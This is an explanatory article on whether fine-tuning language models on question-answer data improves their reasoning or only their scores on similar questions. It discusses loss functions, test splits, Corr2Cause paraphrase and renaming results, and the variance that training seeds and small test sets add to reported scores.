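# Does Fine-Tuning Language Models on Question-Answer Data Improve Their Reasoning, or Only Their Scores on Similar Questions?

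## What fine-tuning on questions and answers does

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains an existing language model further on pairs of prompts and responses, making the model more likely to produce each response when given its prompt. When the pairs are questions and correct answers, the model's score on similar questions usually goes up. Researchers disagree about whether the higher score reflects reasoning that the model can apply to other questions or something much narrower.

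There is no longer much doubt that language models can reason, but there is a dispute about what fine-tuning on questions and answers adds to them. As evidence of reasoning, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites AI-assisted, computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in fluid dynamics. It also reports that the five best models tested answer 96 to 98 percent of a set of easy questions correctly on one try, but average only 85.8 percent when they must succeed consistently across repeated tries and close variants.

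### From pretraining to fine-tuning

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its parameters, which are adjustable numbers, determine those probabilities. Pretraining sets the parameters by having the model repeatedly predict the next token in a vast body of text. The leading models have more than a trillion parameters and are pretrained on tens of trillions of tokens, according to *LoRA Without Regret*, an article from the AI company Thinking Machines. Fine-tuning datasets are far smaller than pretraining datasets.

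Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. If the prompt is "The capital of the United States is", an example from the RLHF Book's *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, the model adds text until it produces an end token or reaches a length limit. It may answer an exam question, or it may continue with more exam questions. An instruction-tuned model is a base model that developers have trained further to treat the prompt as a request and reply to it. Fine-tuning experiments start from both kinds of model, and the choice affects how to interpret the results, because a base model can gain more just from learning that it should respond to a question with an answer.

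At each training step, the program takes a batch of examples, measures how poorly the model predicted the given responses, and adjusts the parameters slightly to improve the predictions. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. The training seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a run, such as the order of the examples. A checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training, and the choice of checkpoint can change a study's conclusion. The survey *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Yu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes one group that saw performance on unfamiliar kinds of question fall and then recover as training went on, and another that saw it rise and then fall.

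Many experiments leave most of the model's weights unchanged. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) freezes each original weight matrix $W$ and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W' = W + \gamma BA$, where $\gamma$ is a constant and training changes only $A$ and $B$. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has about 16.8 million entries, while the smallest possible adapter for it has 8,192. In experiments on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, Thinking Machines found that LoRA matched full fine-tuning on the training objective for small and medium-sized datasets, but fell behind once the data exceeded the adapter's capacity. However, work reviewed in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) found that LoRA keeps a model closer to its pretrained knowledge, while full fine-tuning fits the training data more tightly.

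### The loss, with an example worked by hand

The quantity that SFT reduces, called the loss, is the negative sum of the log-probabilities of the response tokens given the prompt:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1, \dots, y_T$ are the tokens of the response, $y_{<t}$ are the response tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ are the model's parameters. A model generates one token at a time, so the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and taking logarithms turns this product into a sum. The minus sign gives more likely responses a lower loss. Training averages this loss over all the examples.

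The model is trained to predict the answer from the question, but not to predict the question itself. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual for a standard training library, describes this as the default for datasets of prompts and completions.

Take the prompt "Is 91 a prime number?" with the response "No", followed by the token that ends the reply. Suppose (the figures are invented) that the model gives "No" a probability of 0.4 and "Yes" 0.5, with the remaining 0.1 spread over everything else, and that after "No" it gives the end token 0.9. The probability of the full response is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. With natural logarithms, the loss is

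$$-\ln 0.4 - \ln 0.9 \approx 0.916 + 0.105 = 1.02$$

The model gives each candidate token a raw score, then converts the scores into probabilities. The slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability, minus one if the token is correct. Training moves each score against its slope, so at the first position "No" gets an upward push of 0.6, "Yes" gets a downward push of 0.5, and the rest of the vocabulary shares a downward push of 0.1. If the two correct tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.95 some steps later, the loss has dropped to 0.223 + 0.051, or about 0.27.

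This calculation doesn't use the fact that 91 is 7 × 13. The loss falls just as far whether the new parameters make the model better at finding divisors, more likely to answer "No" to every question, or more likely to answer "No" when a question contains 91.

The response could instead be "91 divided by 7 is 13, so 91 has a divisor other than 1 and itself. No." This contains a reasoning trace, the written-out steps that come before an answer. Every token of the trace adds its own term to the loss. The term for "7" is hard to reduce because the model must give "7" a high probability from only the question and the words "91 divided by". Training on the final answer alone, or answer-only training, has no such term. But the loss also gives "so" and "itself" the same weight as "7". *RASFT* (2026), which proposes a modification to SFT, objects that the standard loss trains the model to imitate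 every token of the trace uniformly, even though the trace is only one possible path to the solution. A model inclined to try 3 first and then 7 would be using a sound method, but the training would push it away from that method.

### How much information an answer carries

With a base-2 logarithm, the same loss measures information in bits. A token with probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, the length of the code needed to send it to someone who has the model's predictions. If the model assigns yes and no a probability of one half each, the answer takes $-\log_2 0.5 = 1$ bit. Over a balanced set of yes/no questions, an answer carries at most 1 bit on average.

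A thousand such answers therefore supply at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, about enough to store one ordinary English sentence. A thousand reasoning traces of 300 tokens each supply 300,000 trained tokens. Thinking Machines estimates that the information in supervised training grows roughly with the number of tokens. This gives a high estimate of the mathematical information in the traces, because a fluent model already predicts many of the tokens almost perfectly, and some of the remaining information concerns phrasing rather than mathematics.

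A few short answers can have large effects. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, call it a common confusion to think that one binary label can never provide more than one bit of information. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them gives "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is "yes", it eliminates 1,023 rules and removes ten bits of uncertainty. The average information per answer is still at most one bit, because "yes" had a probability of 1 in 1,024 and the far likelier "no" would have eliminated only one rule. If each question instead splits the remaining rules evenly, each answer eliminates half of them, and the learner needs ten answers to identify the right rule.

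How many examples a model needs depends on how many candidate rules it has. If pretraining has left it with only a few, one or two examples can select the right one. Donoway and colleagues give the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all correct responses. A single example is enough to show which kind of response the trainer wants, because the model can already add.

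Information in the training answers can also be worthless on new questions. If someone assigns the answers at random, a model can still memorise them, and its loss on the training set falls while its loss on new questions stays at the level of chance. The measure that Donoway and colleagues propose, excess description length, deals with this case. It adds up, over the training examples, how much worse the model predicted each answer on first meeting it than the finished model predicts answers to fresh questions from the same source:

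$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[ \ell(\theta_{i-1}; x_i, y_i) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*) \right]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss on example $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the finished model's average loss on the fresh questions. The expected total is zero if the answers are random and positive if they are learnable. Because the fresh questions come from the same source as the training examples, any regularity that holds throughout that source raises the total, whether or not it holds anywhere else.

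### Three readings of a higher score

Questions are in-distribution when they come from the same source as the training questions, and out-of-distribution when they come from a source that differs in a stated way. The difference needs to be stated because a question can be new in one way and familiar in another. For example, four-digit numbers are new in size to a model trained on two-digit numbers, even if the wording is identical. Transfer is a change, positive or negative, in performance on questions that differ in kind from the training questions. The way researchers divide questions between training and testing determines whether an experiment measures in-distribution performance, out-of-distribution performance or transfer.

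Suppose fine-tuning a model on the question "Is N a prime number?", for N from 11 to 100, raises its score from 60 to 89 percent on a test set that is half primes.

The model may have learned a better general procedure, such as trying to divide by 2, 3, 5 and 7. If so, the improvement should persist when the question is reworded ("Does 91 have a divisor other than 1 and itself?") or the test uses different numbers. The score should fall gradually as the numbers get larger, because more divisions create more chances for error. The model might also improve somewhat at related tasks such as reducing fractions.

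A fit to the training source would look the same at first. Every prime between 11 and 100 ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, but only 15 of the 69 non-primes do. A model that answers "Yes" to those endings and "No" to all others scores 89 percent on the balanced set without doing any division. Its score stays the same on new numbers from the same range, but falls to 50 percent, or chance, on a test set in which every number ends in one of those four digits. In the extreme case, the model memorises individual numbers, and the gain would not extend even to unseen numbers from the same range.

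The training may instead have made an existing ability easier to access. In that case, the original model could already find divisors but often guessed or replied in the wrong form, and fine-tuning made the good behaviour more frequent. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, call this elicitation and describe it as reweighting, in which a response's old probability is multiplied by a factor that depends on the training signal. Reweighting can turn a rare response into the usual one, but not if its old probability was practically zero. The gain should then carry over to new questions and wordings, within the limits of what the original model could do, and a small number of examples should produce most of it.

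Researchers can also check directly whether the original model could already solve a question by sampling many answers from it. If the model gets a problem right on 10 percent of tries, 32 tries will include at least one correct answer about 97 percent of the time. Training that raises the single-try score on such problems may have added no new ability. The check only works for questions where a lucky guess is improbable. It is useless for yes/no questions, because random guessing would produce the right answer at least once in ten tries 99.9 percent of the time.

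Some experiments strongly suggest that fine-tuning makes existing abilities easier to access. *Bits That Count* reports that when a model already has an ability, a few bits in a single example can in many cases bring out a large part of its best performance, while teaching a new ability to a comparable level takes orders of magnitude more information. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fine-tuned one. So few parameters seem unlikely to hold a new method of reasoning. But half is the most that this training recovered, and the rest of the gap may have other explanations.

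One training run can involve all of these at once. Donoway and colleagues use a simplified model of learning to show how a required answer format, because it is simple, produces quick early gains before the model more slowly acquires the ability itself. Li and Liu stress that a higher score alone does not show whether training created an ability or elicited one. Even knowing that training created a behaviour would not show that the behaviour is useful, since a last-digit rule that the original model never used would also be new.

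Published accounts differ on what SFT on reasoning traces teaches a model. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) says it teaches answer format, a step-by-step style and the conventions of a task, but warns that it can lead to superficial imitation or memorisation. Yu and colleagues assume that training on long traces forces a model to learn genuine problem-solving. The experiments they review give conflicting results on this, so the assumption seems unproven.

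### Why the reading matters

The best choice of training data depends on which of the three readings is correct. If the ability is already present, a few dozen well-chosen examples may be enough, and ten thousand more would be largely wasted. If the model lacks the procedure, the data has to teach it, and the one-bit arithmetic above is a reason to consider paying for worked solutions. If the model is fitting the source, more questions from that source will raise its score but improve little else.

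If a developer trains a model on questions resembling a benchmark and then reports a ten-point gain, the model has improved on questions of that type, but readers cannot tell from the score alone how far the improvement extends to other questions. People who use the model will not draw their questions from the training source. A skill that depends on a pattern in that source can fail on questions that lack the pattern, and the model's answers will look as confident as before.

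Donoway and colleagues add the safety concern that someone with little data and computing power may be able to bring out a dangerous ability already latent in a model. Teaching a model an ability it lacks is harder, and the difficulty is more predictable. Testing the unmodified model may not distinguish the two cases, because it fails the test in both.

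## How the choice of test questions decides what is measured

Researchers have to change the test questions to tell whether a fine-tuned model has learned a better way to work out answers or has only fit the source of its training questions. What a good score means depends on which features of the questions they change.

### Six steps away from the training questions

Many datasets come from templates, which are fixed sentence patterns with slots for names, numbers or facts. Suppose a model trains on thousands of subtraction problems from a single template. A tester could choose any of the following questions, listed roughly from most to least similar to the training problems.

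| Test | Example |
|---|---|
| (Training question) | Maria has 12 apples and gives away 5. How many are left? |
| New filling | Priya has 31 stamps and gives away 14. How many are left? |
| Paraphrase | Priya gives away 14 of her 31 stamps. How many does she keep? |
| New template | A bus has 31 passengers. At one stop 14 get off and 6 get on. How many are on it now? |
| Harder instance | The same bus makes ten stops. |
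| Another dataset, same skill | Word problems from a school exam by different writers |
| Another task | A logic puzzle |

A model that succeeds on new fillings has done more than memorise individual questions, but it may have learned only a rule as narrow as "when this sentence appears, subtract the second number from the first". That rule fails on the paraphrase, where the smaller number comes first. A model that handles paraphrases doesn't depend on the exact sentence, but it might still be sorting questions into a few familiar types and applying a fixed recipe to each.

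New templates are better at revealing whether a model relies on recipes, because it has to work out which operations the bus problem needs. However, templates in one dataset tend to reflect their writers' habits. If every number in every question matters to the answer, a model can do well on new templates but fail on a question that includes an irrelevant number, such as the driver's age.

It is hard to know how much a model's accuracy should fall on harder problems. Even with a sound method, a model that gets each step right 95 percent of the time will solve only about 90 percent of two-step problems and 60 percent of ten-step problems. A sudden drop just beyond the length of the longest training problems would be more suspicious than a gradual decline.

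Testing a model on a different dataset avoids having the same people write both the training and test questions. In *Generating Effective CoT Traces for Mitigating Causal Hallucination* (2026), for example, researchers fine-tuned models on EventStoryLine, a dataset for judging whether one event caused another, and tested them on two other datasets for the same skill, Causal-TimeBank and MAVEN-ERE. A low score on a second dataset can be hard to interpret, because its writers may have used different criteria for correct answers.

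A gain on a task different from the training questions would be the most impressive result, though it could come from a habit of answering in the requested form. The lack of such a gain is weak evidence that reasoning hasn't improved, since a person can learn long division without getting better at chess.

At every step, the useful comparison is with the same model before fine-tuning. If the model could already solve the bus problem, solving it afterwards isn't evidence of transfer.

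### Random splits and template-wise splits

Researchers often set aside part of one dataset for testing instead of writing new test questions. They can choose individual questions for that part, or choose whole templates and set aside every question made from them.

A dataset might have 20 templates with 50 questions from each. A sample-wise split assigns individual questions at random, say 800 to training and 200 to testing. For each test question, on average about 39 of the 49 other questions from its template are in the training set, so the test consists of new fillings of templates used in training. A template-wise split keeps all the questions from a template together, with 16 templates in training and 4 in testing, so no test question shares a template with a training question.

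A model that has learned only which calculation goes with each training template would score 100 percent on the random split and close to zero on the template-wise split. A model with a general method would score about the same on both, unless the four test templates are unusually easy or hard. That is a real risk, because each template accounts for a quarter of the score.

Ho, Schmid and Yun (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers*, ran this comparison on real data. They fine-tuned three small GPT-3 models on reasoning traces written by a much larger GPT-3 model, keeping only traces that ended in the right answer. Nine of their twelve datasets contained groups of questions that shared a template. They worried that a random split would reduce the test to pattern matching, so they manually sorted the questions in MultiArith (arithmetic word problems) and Date Understanding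 (multiple-choice questions about calendar dates) by template and repeated the experiment with a split based on those templates. Both the random and template-based splits used 70 percent of the questions for training.

| Model size (parameters) | MultiArith, sample-wise | MultiArith, template-wise | Date Understanding, sample-wise | Date Understanding, template-wise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 billion | 5.6% | 5.4% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
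| 1.3 billion | 13.9% | 7.5% | 38.7% | 35.2% |
| 6.7 billion | 34.4% | 21.4% | 60.4% | 49.1% |

With the stricter split, the largest model lost 13 points on MultiArith, more than a third of its score. It lost 11 points on Date Understanding, where guessing scores about 17 percent, so it kept roughly three quarters of its margin over chance. The smallest model had learned so little that the stricter split could hardly lower its scores.

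Ho and colleagues conclude that the fine-tuned models retain meaningful reasoning ability. The largest model's results partly support this. Before fine-tuning, it scored 5 percent on MultiArith and 15 percent on Date Understanding when prompted to think step by step, well below its template-wise scores after fine-tuning. But the random split clearly overstated what it learned. Differences of a few points elsewhere in the table may be due to chance, since one question in the original Date Understanding test set is worth 0.9 points. All the fine-tuning used reasoning traces, so the comparison doesn't show how well training on answers alone would have worked.

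### Corr2Cause: from causal graphs to questions

Another approach is to reword the test without changing the trained model. The best-known example uses Corr2Cause, a dataset that Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* Each question is whether a causal claim follows from a list of correlations.

A program generates the questions from causal graphs, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly causes, and no loops. Jin and colleagues produced all such graphs with two to six variables, counting graphs that differed only in their labels as one, which gave 6,325. For each graph, the program works out which variables correlate and which become independent once others are held fixed. Different graphs can imply the same pattern, and then correlational data cannot distinguish them, however much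 there is. The program groups graphs with the same pattern into 2,376 sets, called Markov equivalence classes.

For every pair of variables in a group, the program creates six hypotheses. Either variable may cause the other directly, either may cause the other indirectly, or the two may share a common cause or a common effect. A hypothesis counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the group.

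For example, suppose A correlates with C, B correlates with C, and A is independent of B. The hypothesis to test is that A directly causes C. The correlations show that C is linked to both A and B. If causation ran in a chain from A through C to B, or the other way, A and B would correlate. They would also correlate if C caused both. The only remaining possibility is that A and B each cause C, so the hypothesis is valid. If there are only two variables, A and B, and they correlate, the hypothesis that A directly causes B is invalid, because B might cause A.

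Finally, the program converts all this into text. Every premise begins with the same sentence about a closed system of variables, and each of the six relations has a single template, such as "A directly causes B". The dataset uses only 65 distinct tokens.

Each group of six-variable graphs yields 90 hypotheses, and the 2,207 such groups supply 198,630 of the 207,972 questions. Jin and colleagues put 205,734 questions in the training set, 1,162 in the test set and 1,076 in a development set, which they used to choose training settings. They put all the two- and three-variable questions in the test and development sets, and drew the rest of those sets at random from the questions about larger graphs. About 95 percent of the test questions therefore involve graph sizes that also appear in training, and all of them use the same six hypothesis templates as the training questions. Many test premises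 probably also appear in training with a different hypothesis.

### What happened when the wording changed

Only about 15 percent of the hypotheses in the experiments' test set are valid, so a model that always answers "invalid" is right 85 percent of the time. For this reason, the main measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of "valid" answers that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of valid hypotheses that the model finds):

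$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

On an F1 scale of 0 to 100, always answering "invalid" scores 0 and always answering "valid" scores 26.4. Of the 2023-era models that Jin and colleagues tested without fine-tuning, the best scored 33.4, and GPT-4 scored 29.1.

Fine-tuning seemed to solve the problem. RoBERTa-Large MNLI scored highest, at 94.7. It is an older type of language model that assigns a label instead of writing text, and it had already been trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers then tested the same fine-tuned models on two altered versions of the test set.

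In the first version, they paraphrased the hypotheses and left the premises unchanged. For example, "A directly causes B" became "A directly affects B", and the sentence about a common effect became "A and B together cause some other variable(s)". In the second, they renamed the variables by reversing the alphabet, so A, B and C became Z, Y and X. They had noticed that some phrases in the original questions, such as "a cause for" and "for D but", predicted the label, and they wanted to break those associations.

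| Fine-tuned model | Original F1 | Paraphrased F1 | Renamed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 55.5 | 67.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3 | 56.0 | 32.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 56.4 | 53.9 |
| BERT-Base | 69.3 | 61.1 | 35.2 |

After renaming, GPT-2 Large did little better than a model that answers "valid" to everything. BERT-Base had the lowest original score of all 17 fine-tuned models, 25 points behind RoBERTa-Large MNLI, but beat RoBERTa-Large MNLI by almost 6 points on paraphrases. The original scores would therefore have been a poor basis for choosing between these two models for users who phrase their questions differently.

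Renaming variables hurt 15 of the 17 models more than paraphrasing did. This is surprising, because a new variable name leaves the question's template unchanged and should be the easiest change to handle. However, the training questions used only the first six letters of the alphabet as names. Evidently, a name outside that range can differ more from the training data than a new sentence does.

After renaming, RoBERTa-Large MNLI's F1 stayed above 70 for direct causes, common causes and common effects, but fell to 45 and 29 for the two kinds of indirect cause. When it labeled an indirect cause valid, it was still usually right (precision was 91 and 83 percent), but it missed most of the valid ones (recall dropped to 30 and 18 percent). This looks more like partial knowledge tied to familiar strings than random guessing.

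All these experiments also used a flawed first version of Corr2Cause, in which every hypothesis appeared twice. For example, "A is a parent of B" and "B is a child of A" were both written as "A directly causes B". Some duplicates fell on different sides of the split. The second version removes them and is exactly half the size. The question counts above are for this second version, but the scores are from the first.

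The original scores would have been misleadingly high if the training and test sets had shared questions, but the published counts suggest that they didn't. The researchers removed overlaps only from the development set, yet the three parts of the second version add up to exactly the number of distinct questions. The total would have been larger if training and test questions had overlapped. The overlap therefore seems to have been between the development and test sets, where it could have influenced the choice of training settings but could not have given models the answers. Jin and colleagues expect little or no change in the results.

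### Does a paraphrase test reasoning or reading?

A model could know how to work out causal relations and still fail on a paraphrase because it doesn't understand the new wording, so failures on Corr2Cause's paraphrased questions may not show a lack of reasoning. The original template for common effects contains the technical word "collider". The paraphrase drops that word and reads "A and B together cause some other variable(s)", which could mean that neither is sufficient alone. A small model that relied on the word "collider" to choose its procedure would have trouble with the paraphrase, however much it knew about graphs.

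The renaming results are harder to explain that way, since swapping A for Z leaves every other word in place. The models may never have learned to treat Z as a variable name in this kind of problem, but a procedure that works only for A to F is still not the full causal rule, which doesn't depend on what the variables are called.

There is also evidence that the paraphrases are understandable. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five language models through the PC algorithm, a standard causal-discovery method, without fine-tuning them on Corr2Cause. The algorithm starts with a link between every pair of variables, removes the links between variables that are independent, and then works out the direction of the remaining links. The researchers split the algorithm into eight questions,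 with a few worked examples for each. Performance held up when they renamed variables or paraphrased the hypotheses, even though the worked examples used the original wording. The result shows that the altered questions are answerable and that following explicit steps can protect a model against changes in wording, but it doesn't show why RoBERTa failed, since these were different and generally more capable models.

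Sun, Nogueira and Silva (2025) argue in *Structured Thinking Matters* that the drop suggests the best fine-tuned model had probably memorised superficial cues. Memorisation seems to explain much of the gain from fine-tuning, but not all of it. Before fine-tuning, LLaMA-7B called almost everything valid and had an F1 of 26.8. Fine-tuning added 65 points on the original wording. If the untrained model would have scored about the same on the paraphrases, fine-tuning added about 30 points there, nearly half as much. This is an estimate because Jin and colleagues report scores on the altered tests only for fine-tuned models.

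A better experiment would test reading comprehension separately. Researchers could ask the model whether the original and paraphrased hypotheses mean the same thing, then count only the questions where it answers yes. They could also train on several wordings of each hypothesis and test on a held-out one. If performance recovered, the original failure would have been largely a problem with language.

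### Newer models and causal questions

Several later groups prompted newer models with Corr2Cause questions without fine-tuning them. In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) gave reasoning models a single prompt that outlined the PC algorithm. OpenAI's o3-mini reached an F1 of 66.3 and DeepSeek-R1 reached 64.6. Splitting the algorithm into four prompts raised the scores to 83.8 and 79.8. Qwen3-32B's score also depended on how it approached the question. Sun and colleagues (2025) got 32.7 when they asked for a direct yes or no, and 48.3 when the model first wrote out a graph.

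The o3-mini score is lower than RoBERTa's 94.7 on the original questions but higher than RoBERTa's 55.5 on the paraphrases. The second comparison may be fairer, because the original wording was no more familiar to o3-mini than a paraphrase. That assumes o3-mini hadn't already seen the dataset, which had been public since 2023.

Chen, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on 3,500 templated questions about the size of a causal effect. The training responses were full reasoning traces from a larger model. They made the questions by copying the method used to build the CaLM benchmark. On CaLM, the model's accuracy rose from 27 percent to 51 percent after a brief round of supervised fine-tuning, and to 70 percent after the main round of training. OpenAI's o3 scored 55 percent.

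They also built five altered test sets, which cover several of the steps described earlier. One rewords the whole problem, and another rewords it and leaves out the sentence that names the type of effect. A third contains only questions that require the model to adjust for a common cause. The fourth adds two irrelevant facts. The fifth removes two necessary facts, so the correct response is that information is missing. For two versions of the model trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, rewording lowered average accuracy from about 93 to 86 percent. This drop is much smaller than the one on Corr2Cause, but the model, the training and the scoring all differ, so it isn't clear which of them explains the gap. Reinforcement learning alone doesn't guarantee a small drop, since *Towards Generalizable Reasoning* (2026) reports that models trained with it frequently overfit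 familiar benchmarks and fail on rephrasings, distractors and harder variants.

Another problem with comparing fine-tuned and general models on a benchmark of this kind is that the answer key can contradict the plain English meaning of a question. Chen and colleagues print a sample question in which the variable "appearance" has a 0.4358 probability of being high when traffic congestion is low and a 0.0511 probability when congestion is high. The question asks whether, in the low-congestion cases, appearance would have been more likely to be high if congestion had been high. In plain English the answer is no, but the answer in the key is "yes", because it is based on subtracting the second probability from the first, which gives a positive number.

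Such answer keys mark a model wrong for reading the question correctly, but a model trained on them can learn their convention. On this type of question, o3 scored 30 percent, compared with 84 percent on questions about average effects. SFT raised the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 16 to 47 percent. One sample can't show how many questions have this problem, but some of the fine-tuned model's advantage may come from learning the key's convention.

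### Close variants of easy questions

The strongest current models handle reworded questions far better than the fine-tuned models of 2023 did, but they still make mistakes. Humanity's First Exam, the set of easy questions from Kelly and colleagues, tests this without any fine-tuning. Its 544 prompts are grouped in families of four. Each family has one seed question and three variations that change its wording, objects or layout, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. In one prompt, the model has to count how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

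The top five models all scored 100 percent when allowed four attempts, so they could solve these problems. They averaged lower under the strict scoring, which requires success on every try and every variant, because they did not solve them consistently. Across all 18 models, the gap between the lenient and strict scores ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

Part of the gap comes from requiring several correct answers, which lowers a score even if every variant is as easy as the original. A model with an independent 97 percent chance of getting each answer right would get four in a row only 88.5 percent of the time. Comparing success across four variants with success on four repeats of the same prompt would isolate the effect of rewording.

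The questions are also harder for models than a random sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept a seed question only if at least one of five models from early 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. Visual perception accounts for 73 percent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with perception than with text and symbols. The exam therefore gives less reason for concern about text questions like those in most fine-tuning studies than the overall scores suggest.

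## How much results vary with the split, the seed and the test size

Even with well-chosen test questions, repeating an experiment rarely gives the same score. Chance affects which questions or templates end up in the training set. The training seed also affects the result, partly by setting the starting values of any new parameters. The model usually samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on one try and miss it on the next. The test questions are also a sample of those the researchers could have asked, and a small sample can be unusually easy or hard by chance.

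### The standard error of an accuracy

Suppose a model would answer a proportion $p$ of all possible questions of some kind correctly. On $n$ questions drawn independently, its score varies around $p$ with a standard deviation, called the standard error, of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95 percent of the time, the score falls within 1.96 standard errors of $p$.

| Test questions | Standard error if $p$ = 50% | Range of 95% of scores | Standard error if $p$ = 80% |
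|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.1 points | 32% to 68% | 7.3 points |
| 100 | 5.0 points | 40% to 60% | 4.0 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | 47% to 53% | 1.3 points |

Halving the standard error of a score takes four times as many questions. The difference between two scores has a larger standard error than either score. If two models each score about 50 percent on separate sets of 100 questions, the difference has a standard error of 7.1 points, so a gap of less than 14 points could easily be luck. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends reporting the standard error and the number of questions beside every score.

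### Why templates make this worse

The formula assumes that each question is a fresh draw, but a model that fails one question from a template will probably fail others from it. Let $m$ be the number of test questions per template, and $\rho$ the correlation between results on two questions from the same template. The effective sample size, meaning the number of independent questions that would give an equally precise score, is

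$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The template-wise split described earlier had 200 test questions, 50 from each of 4 templates. If the model answers either all or none of each template's questions correctly, $\rho$ is 1 and the effective sample size is 200/50, or 4. Even a weak correlation of 0.1 reduces it to about 34.

Suppose the model has an even chance of solving each template. The score then has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/4}$, or 25 points, between splits, compared with 3.5 points for 200 independent questions. One split in 16 gives a score of 100 percent, and the researchers may report that the skill transfers fully to new templates. Another one in 16 gives zero, and they may report that the model memorised its training templates. The training method and the dataset are identical in both cases. (This treats the four templates as independent draws. If exactly 10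 of the dataset's 20 templates are solvable, the standard deviation is slightly lower, at 23 points.)

*FormStruct-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models read the layout of forms, is a real benchmark with this structure. It has 1,100 test documents but only 11 test templates. If a model got either all or none of each template's documents right and averaged 50 percent, the standard error would be 15 points, compared with 1.5 for 1,100 independent documents. The small number of templates also makes the test unrepresentative. Training forms have between one and eight regions, but every test form has four to six, so the score doesn't measure how well models read very simple or very complex layouts.

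In practice, correlations are usually well below 1. Miller measured the effect for Anthropic models on MGSM, which repeats each school maths problem in several languages. Allowing for the repeated problems raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points. The 2,500 questions therefore give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On DROP, which has many questions about each reading passage, the standard error tripled, but on RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

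### Experiments that repeat the split

*MatheMagic* (2025) found that results varied with which task was held out. It fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on eight maths tasks that transform the usual rules, tested it on a ninth, and repeated this with different tasks held out. Performance on the held-out task fell by 25.5 percent in one split and rose by 0.4 percent in another. With only one of these splits, the researchers could have concluded either that the training did serious harm or that it made no difference. Neither result shows transfer, and they concluded that the model had memorised superficial patterns. Some of the variation is probably not due to chance, since some tasks may be harder or less like the others.

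A large effect can survive a change of split. *Logical Judgments Under Pressure* (2026) tested whether a trained prefix, a set of learned numbers placed before the question, could reverse a model's verdict on a logical argument. It divided the forms of argument among training, development and test sets in four different ways. Trained prefixes reversed more verdicts than random ones in all 16 combinations of model, direction and split, but the size of the effect varied. In one split, trained prefixes reversed 93.6 percent of verdicts and random ones reversed 24.0 percent. This method doesn't change the model's own parameters, so the results don't show how stable full fine-tuning would be.

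### The same data with another training seed

GLUE and SuperGLUE are collections of language-understanding tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on 13 of these tasks, using the same five seeds for each. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.07 points on QQP, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, but 18.2 points on SuperGLUE's version of RTE, which asks whether one sentence follows from another. (The paper labels these figures variances, but its formula takes the square root.)

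The average RTE score was 69.6 percent, with a spread of 18 points, which suggests that some runs failed outright. For example, three runs at 85 percent and two at 47, which is close to guessing, would produce almost exactly these figures. Runs with similar scores can also give different answers to individual questions. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the standard deviation was only 2.8 points, but a typical pair of runs differed on 21 percent of the questions.

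Models that score about the same on familiar questions can differ widely in how well they transfer. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a large dataset of the same kind as RTE. Every run scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on MNLI's own development questions. The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs such as "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor", where the first does not imply the second. Accuracy on these pairs ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent. They attribute this to many different solutions fitting the training data equally well, with the seed affecting which one the model reaches. Someone who trained BERT only once could have found either no transfer or a good deal of it, and could not have predicted which from the MNLI score.

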